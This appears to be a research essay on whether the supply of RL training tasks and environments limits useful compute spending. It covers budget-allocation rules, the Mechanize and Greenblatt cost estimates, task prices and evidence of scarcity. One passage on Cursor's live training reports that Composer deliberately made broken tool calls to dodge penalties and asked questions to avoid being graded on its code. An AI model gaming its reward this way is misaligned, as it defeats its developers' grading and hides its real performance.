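The test used 500 environments, but the generator could produce only 384 distinct structures. The generator combined four options for how the agent interacts with its environment, four sets of tools, three formats for results and eight kinds of stored state or error behaviour (4 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 384). The other 116 environments reused structures in different worlds, so some of the success may have come from new worlds rather than structural variety. More computing power can't produce additional structures until someone designs a new kind of variation.

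### Problems with the budget calculation

The published rule doesn't follow from its own equations. To get the most from a budget, a developer should spend until the last dollar on each quantity reduces the loss by the same amount. If one more unit of D costs c, that condition is:

α × K × D^(−α−1) / c = λ

Here λ is the reduction per dollar, which falls as the budget grows. Solving for D gives a value proportional to (1/λ)^(1/(1+α)). The exponent 1/(1+α) is 0.71 for environments, 0.79 for tasks and 0.90 for attempts. As the budget rises, attempts should therefore grow fastest and environments slowest, the reverse of the published order. A loss term with a high α shrinks quickly, so spending more on it soon gains little.

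Under the rule, most of the budget also goes unspent. In the formula, total cost is the sum of each quantity times its fixed unit price. If the budget grows 32-fold and no quantity grows more than 3.2-fold, total cost grows at most 3.2-fold.

Correcting the algebra wouldn't produce a reliable rule, because the formula understates the cost of attempts. It includes the number of attempts per task but doesn't multiply it by the number of tasks. Going from 8 attempts to 16 on every task doubles the cost of attempts across the whole pool. A realistic cost formula might still put attempts last, but He and colleagues haven't derived that result.

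The prices don't match the budget either. By the paper's conversion, the test budget was worth about $400 of computing time. At the listed prices, 500 environments would cost $2,050 and 9,800 tasks would cost $1,764. One caption gives the task price per thousand tasks, but even then the environments alone would cost about five times the budget. The formula instead prices each environment at the equivalent of about 38 cents. If the listed prices are right, a fair comparison would have given the attempts-only run several times as much computing power. The claim by He and colleagues that their rule makes computing power up to 1.7 times as effective is therefore unreliable, although the measured success rates are unaffected.

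### When environments cost too much

He and colleagues found that the number of environments shouldn't always grow fastest. In software engineering, grading an attempt took 41 seconds and 19% of attempts failed to run properly. After accounting for both, the recommended growth rates were almost equal, at C^0.28 for environments and C^0.29 for tasks.

Structural variants look like especially poor value when a developer has several worlds. Their exponent is about the same as that for tasks, but at the listed prices a generated environment costs 23 times as much as a task. He et al. therefore recommend buying tasks before structural variants in this case.

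They estimate that new worlds are the best purchase at prices up to about $40 each, and acknowledge that a repository with a working grader probably costs more. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *SWE-Next* that building a separate environment for each repository quickly becomes the largest systems cost. They examined 102,582 code changes from 3,971 repositories and got 2,308 usable tasks. But some repositories may cost less than $40, since the manual checks for SWE-smith took only about eight minutes per repository. The website copies that developers buy for $20,000 cost far more than $40.

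A large developer can justify paying more than the $40 limit for an environment that makes its attempts useful, though, because each attempt costs much more. Attempts in the mathematics experiment averaged 2,600 tokens. Xiaomi's attempts are more than 40 times as long, and its models are much larger.

### Other experiments on tasks and attempts

Tan and colleagues found that a model can see each mathematics problem 25 times without much harm. The substantial benefit from extra tasks in the experiments by He and colleagues is consistent with this, because most of their task curve covers levels of repetition at which Tan and colleagues would expect overfitting. Every run had 256,000 groups of attempts, which is about 800 per task with 320 tasks and 25 per task with 10,240. Doubling the tasks again, to about 12 groups each, added only 0.3 points.

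Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) favour repeated attempts much more strongly in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the number of attempts per problem, the number of problems in each update and the number of updates. The best number of attempts rose with the computing budget and levelled off at 512 for problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time, and sooner for harder problems. With few attempts, training tended to improve results on some problems while leaving others unsolved. More attempts spread the improvement more evenly.

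Cheng and colleagues advise developers who can repeat problems to use fewer problems in each update and make more attempts at each one. This doesn't imply that a small total pool of problems is enough. When they cut the pool from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts per problem levelled off at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. The larger pool made more attempts worthwhile, which is direct evidence that the supply of tasks can limit how much computing power a developer can put to good use.

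Smaller increases in attempts seem to help little. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), going from 4 attempts to 16 raised average accuracy consistently but only slightly. With easy training problems, it lowered the chance that the model would solve a test problem at least once in 256 tries.

The number of tasks also doesn't reflect their difficulty. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that training a model on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty worked as well as training it on 500 easy ones, but He and colleagues would count the easy set as five times as large.

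The best way to divide a budget probably changes as training grows. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced the 11-repository collection that He and colleagues later used for coding. It concluded that the variety of repositories was probably not limiting performance, and recommended collecting more attempts. But its models learned by imitating at most 491 attempts, so they had barely begun to use the available tasks. He and colleagues' models practised on a far larger scale, where they learned much less from another attempt at a familiar task.

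## Whether task supply limits useful spending on compute

Each attempt at a task costs far more at a leading developer than in these small experiments, so the price of a task can look trivial beside the cost of training on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) conclude in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay much more for each task. All three work at Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks, so they benefit if developers agree.

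### Why Mechanize expected tasks to cost thousands of dollars

Their calculation, from August 2025, starts with the length of an attempt. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks averaged about 20,000 tokens, and attempts at the newest training tasks about 100,000. Lengths were growing roughly fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the amount customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, because a developer that uses its computers for training gives up that income. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs:

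500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

Developers also use the same task in several research and production runs. Five uses bring the total to $2,400. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the total is $480. Even then, Erdil and colleagues considered it inefficient to spend much less than about $500 on a task. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected developers to move from generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on a project.

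Erdil and colleagues reason that tasks and computing power are complements, so a developer that spends far too little on one wastes most of what it spends on the other. They compare this to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. But complements don't have to cost similar amounts, and even the right tyres cost a small fraction of the price of the car. A $2,000 task is worth buying only if the model learns enough more from it than from a $100 task to justify the higher price. On these figures, better checking that made the same attempts 10% more useful would be worth up to $240 per task. Erdil and colleagues don't measure how much more a model learns from an expensive task.

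### Greenblatt's lower estimate

Two weeks later, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, made the same kind of estimate and got a lower figure. He put the computing cost of a hard software engineering task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figures imply a number of attempts within his range (320 over five runs) but a higher cost per attempt ($7.50).

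Greenblatt agreed with the direction of Mechanize's post but thought it overstated spending on the average environment, perhaps by ten times or more. He wrote that many training tasks are smaller than the ones Mechanize had in mind, and that customers may pay three times what the computing costs the developer. He also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning compute, because they already had an industrial process for buying more compute but no equivalent for environments. He accepted that the gap would be smaller for the hardest software engineering tasks.

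Another reader, commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thought Greenblatt's figure should be 10 or 100 times higher. This reader assumed 100 updates of about 100 attempts each, or 10,000 in total. That seems reasonable for an environment with many tasks, but a single task would rarely get that many attempts.

Mechanize's estimate is also too high because it assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. Xiaomi used 16 attempts of about 130,000 tokens, which would cost only $31 per run at the same customer price. But that price is too low in one respect, because it covers only generating the attempts, and the developer also has to update the model. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes one run that used 192 processors to generate attempts and 64 to update the model, and another that used 128 for each. Updating therefore cost a third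 as much as generation in the first run and the same amount in the second. If Greenblatt is right about the markup, correcting for both the markup and the cost of updating lowers the price from $15 per million tokens to between $7 and $10.

Some leading developers may be running attempts as long as Mechanize predicted. A speaker from Cursor said in a talk published by AI Engineer that attempts on realistic work use hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.

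### What tasks cost a year later

Mechanize's price forecast seems to have been too high for ordinary tasks. In early 2026, about halfway through the forecast period, most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though the rare $20,000 task was well above the forecast. There seems to be no comparable American price from after August 2026. The Chinese prices reported in November were no higher, but they may not have included graders.

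These prices fall between what the two sides would recommend. If a task uses $2,400 of compute, Greenblatt's ratio of one tenth implies a price of $240, while spending as much on the task as on compute implies $2,400.

Mechanize was right that demand for expert work would grow, but that work has not replaced automatically generated tasks. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have kept using them.

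### How many tasks $10 billion would need

On Mechanize's figures, 100,000 tasks absorb $240 million of compute, and a developer that wants to spend $10 billion on reinforcement learning needs about 4.2 million tasks. These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. In this table, each row except the last changes one of them:

| Assumptions | Compute per task | Tasks needed for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
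| Mechanize's figures | $2,400 | 4.2 million |
| Attempts of 100,000 tokens | $480 | 20.8 million |
| Attempts of 2 million tokens | $9,600 | 1.0 million |
| 16 attempts per task | $600 | 16.7 million |
| $5 per million tokens | $800 | 12.5 million |
| One use per task | $480 | 20.8 million |
| 25 uses per task | $12,000 | 0.8 million |
| 16 attempts of 130,000 tokens at $5 per million, five uses | $52 | 192 million |

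The quantities multiply, so doubling any of them halves the number of tasks needed. The assumptions about length and reuse therefore matter most, because they are the most uncertain. Plausible lengths differ by a factor of 20 and plausible reuse by a factor of 25, compared with 4 for attempts and 3 for the price.

A developer can reuse a task in separate training runs or repeat it within one run. Mechanize's five uses are in separate runs, where each new copy of the model sees the task for the first time. That kind of reuse ends when new models can already do the task before training starts. Tan and colleagues tested repetition within one run and found that 25 repeats of mathematics problems did little harm. A task used five times in each of five runs would count as 25 uses.

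Cheaper computing increases the number of tasks needed to spend $10 billion on compute. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that model prices fell 41%, and *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) also describes crashing token prices. Cutting Mechanize's $15 by 41% raises the number of tasks needed from 4.2 million to 7.1 million. Greenblatt's argument also raises it. If the average task uses only $240 of compute, a developer needs 42 million tasks to spend the same amount, but has less reason to pay thousands of dollars for each one.

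Buying that many tasks from experts is unrealistic. Foody estimates that some leading developers buy 50,000 a month, and at that rate even 4.2 million would take about seven years. Those 4.2 million would cost between $830 million and $8.3 billion at the usual prices. By Mechanize's figures, a year of buying 50,000 tasks a month would absorb about $1.4 billion of compute.

However, $10 billion may be more than any developer now spends on reinforcement learning. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on all research and development compute in 2026, including pretraining and experiments. A $2 billion reinforcement learning budget would require about 830,000 tasks, which a developer could plausibly obtain by combining purchased, in-house and generated tasks. These estimates are minimums because they include compute spent on tasks from which the model learns nothing, so useful training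 may require more tasks.

### Whether better environments would cause a jump

Greenblatt expected better environments to help sustain the trend in AI progress rather than push progress above it. His post was mainly a response to the argument that developers had increased their reinforcement learning compute while using poor environments, so capabilities would jump once good environments arrived. He replied that better environments had probably already caused much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. In his view, a steady trend depends on a series of advances that each seem large to the people making them, and progress would slow without new ones.

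He considered the objection that companies might only recently have started to take environment quality seriously. He answered that they would be moving effort from other projects that were nearly as useful, so the net gain would be modest. Another objection was that companies might be making serious mistakes in their training runs and would soon correct them. He thought they would keep making such mistakes, because they are always moving to larger runs and new computing clusters. Even a correction equivalent to four times as much compute, he argued, would bring only about half a year of progress.

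Another objection was based on OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which some people attributed to a new way of checking answers. Greenblatt doubted that a method for checking written proofs would help much with software engineering, where tests already do most of the checking. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same method.

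The most relevant objection is that AI models might learn to build good environments for themselves, which would produce better models that could build better environments. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, because models would help people build environments long before they could do it alone. He guessed that an engineer needs a few days to make a new class of environment, and that models might be able to do such work reliably about three years after he wrote.

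Events have supported the gradual part of this prediction, but its timing may have been too cautious. Within a year, AI agents had written the applications in CUA-Gym, though these were fairly simple copies. His broader claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast models would have improved with the old environments. It is also compatible with a shortage, because if better environments were needed to maintain the trend, progress would slow when developers could no longer get them.

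### Reasons to think tasks are already scarce

Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck and cite the AI researcher Kevin Lu's argument that scaling environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress. Kourabi and Patel point to the labour needed to build most tasks from scratch.

They also report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This shows how much a developer can gain by adding tasks and compute together, and that OpenAI found enough tasks to keep improving during that time.

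More recent evidence suggests that developers have run low on the easiest kind of task to collect and moved on to kinds that take more work. In an October 2026 interview with the podcast Silicon Valley 101, a researcher at Scale AI said that buyers had quickly collected most of the expert rubrics that were easy to obtain, and that demand had moved towards environments. A Berkeley researcher, also interviewed, disagreed that rubrics were nearly finished, especially for work that requires expert judgement. The Scale AI researcher then said he had meant rubrics for plain text answers, and that even for those, demand was smaller but still large.

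Mercor estimates that the leading developers have obtained only 2–5% of the data they need, according to Huxiu. Mercor sells that data, and its estimate depends on how much one thinks developers need. A Chinese training team quoted by Huxiu gives a more useful figure, saying that 10,000 to 100,000 good items can make a model quite capable in some specialist fields. If each of the 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval test needed that many, the total would be 440,000 to 4.4 million items. At 50,000 a month, that would take about nine months to seven years. A large developer could obtain the lower number, but the upper one would seriously constrain it unless programs could generate most of the items.

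### Training on live product use

Developers can get some training signal without building any tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor has trained its Composer model on the requests of people using its code editor. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then checks the new version on Cursor's own tests and releases it if there is no serious decline.

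The main advantage is realism, because Cursor can reproduce the computer that runs a programmer's code but can't easily simulate the programmer. In a comparison on live users, this training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, made dissatisfied replies 3.13% less likely, and cut response time by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but they came from a product people were already using, and nobody had to write the tasks.

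Grading is still a problem in live training. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both faults. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks faster than a simulation does, since a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score.

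The method has also used fairly little compute so far. If each cycle used three billion tokens, about as many as Xiaomi uses in one update, repeating it every five hours for a year would cost about $79 million at $15 per million tokens. A company with much more traffic could use more compute, but the rewards are noisy, and a live request normally produces a single attempt rather than a group to compare. Feedback will also arrive less often as agents work for hours without supervision. And a developer can't train a model on accounting this way until accountants find the model useful enough to try.

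### Longer tasks and AI-built environments

Longer tasks could ease a shortage much more. Suppose a developer doubles its spending on compute while the average attempt becomes five times as long. At a constant price per token, it needs only 40% as many tasks as before.

That saving may not last, because models learn to do the same work with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. To keep attempts long, developers would have to keep making tasks harder, and a long task usually takes more effort to build and check.

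AI-built environments could do the most to remove the limit because they are so cheap, but bugs and reliance on stronger models still hold them back. So far they have eased the shortage most clearly in coding and simple business software, where a program can check the result.

### Signs of a shortage in 2026

In a severe shortage, developers would bid up the price of a good task until it was close to the value of the compute it makes useful. The top of the usual price range, $2,000, is near Mechanize's figure of $2,400, but the bottom is far below it. No published series shows whether prices rose during 2026.

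Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate, which sells environments for finance, has mid-eight-figure annualized revenue, or roughly $5 million per employee. Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, describes a seller of real company records that passed $100 million in annualized revenue after raising only $3.7 million. Buyers are evidently paying well for material they can't easily produce. But the fast growth of such small firms also suggests that new suppliers can enter the market quickly, which makes a lasting shortage less likely.

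A developer short of tasks would also make variants of the ones it has. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers do this, and may buy 100,000 items and turn them into 300,000 by changing their form. This could indicate scarcity, but it would make sense whatever new tasks cost if variants are cheap to make and the model learns from them.

The clearest example of tasks wasting compute is an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, a large open model, on coding tasks. For 55% of the problems, on average, every attempt succeeded, and the hardware that updates the model spent 74% of the time waiting. Replacing the mastered problems with ones the model could still learn from would have more than doubled the supply of usable attempts. But the hardware could have processed about five times as many usable attempts as it received, so slow generation also caused much of the delay. Chen and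 colleagues used a public collection of tasks to study training systems, and a leading developer would probably have had harder tasks.

The share of its budget that a developer spends on tasks is ambiguous evidence of scarcity. The share should grow if tasks are scarce but available, but it might stay low if the developer can't buy more at any price. Reports put environment spending by OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of millions of dollars a year each. For OpenAI, that is a few percent of its projected spending on research compute. If half of that compute went to reinforcement learning, Greenblatt's ratio of one tenth would imply about $950 million in environment spending, which is close to some of the higher reported plans. The published figures fit his prediction better than Mechanize's, but they don't show whether developers wanted to buy more.

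If tasks were the main limit, reinforcement learning compute should also grow more slowly than developers would like, or some of it should sit unused. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably below 5%. They thought better Chinese data suppliers would help Chinese developers increase this share if they had enough compute. No growth rate for reinforcement learning compute in 2026 seems to be public.

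Some evidence suggests that computing power was the scarcer resource. Huxiu reports that researchers at Chinese developers may help label data while their teams wait for processors. A developer with too few tasks would instead have idle processors. Huxiu also cites an insider who says that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. This suggests that good data takes a great deal of skilled labour, even where processors are in short supply.

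Developers' statements suggest that both compute and tasks matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that performance in reinforcement learning rises steadily with the logarithm of training time, as Chen and colleagues report. This implies that Anthropic had enough useful tasks over the range it tested, though each equal gain takes more compute than the last. DeepSeek emphasizes the scale and variety of its tasks, but its scores also kept rising when it extended training. Neither company has described a training run that stopped improving for lack of tasks.

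### Other possible limits

Several other things could stop extra compute from helping:

- Generating long attempts can be too slow to keep the rest of the system busy, and in three other runs by Chen and colleagues the hardware that updates the model also waited at least 30% of the time.
- Isolated software setups can fail in large numbers, as they did when Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 attempts at once and some setups took an hour to start.
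- Long attempts can become outdated while they are still in progress, because other attempts have already changed the model, and learning from them can make training unstable.
- The underlying model may be too small or know too little to learn the work, whatever tasks it practises on.
- The returns to reinforcement learning may simply be low: the philosopher Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that it takes about 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers.

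Epoch AI replies that Ord's estimate comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. It also argues that developers have probably improved the returns since then, largely through better and more diverse tasks. If so, the low returns in the early charts may be partly due to the tasks OpenAI had at the time, and a better supply of tasks would make further spending on compute more worthwhile.
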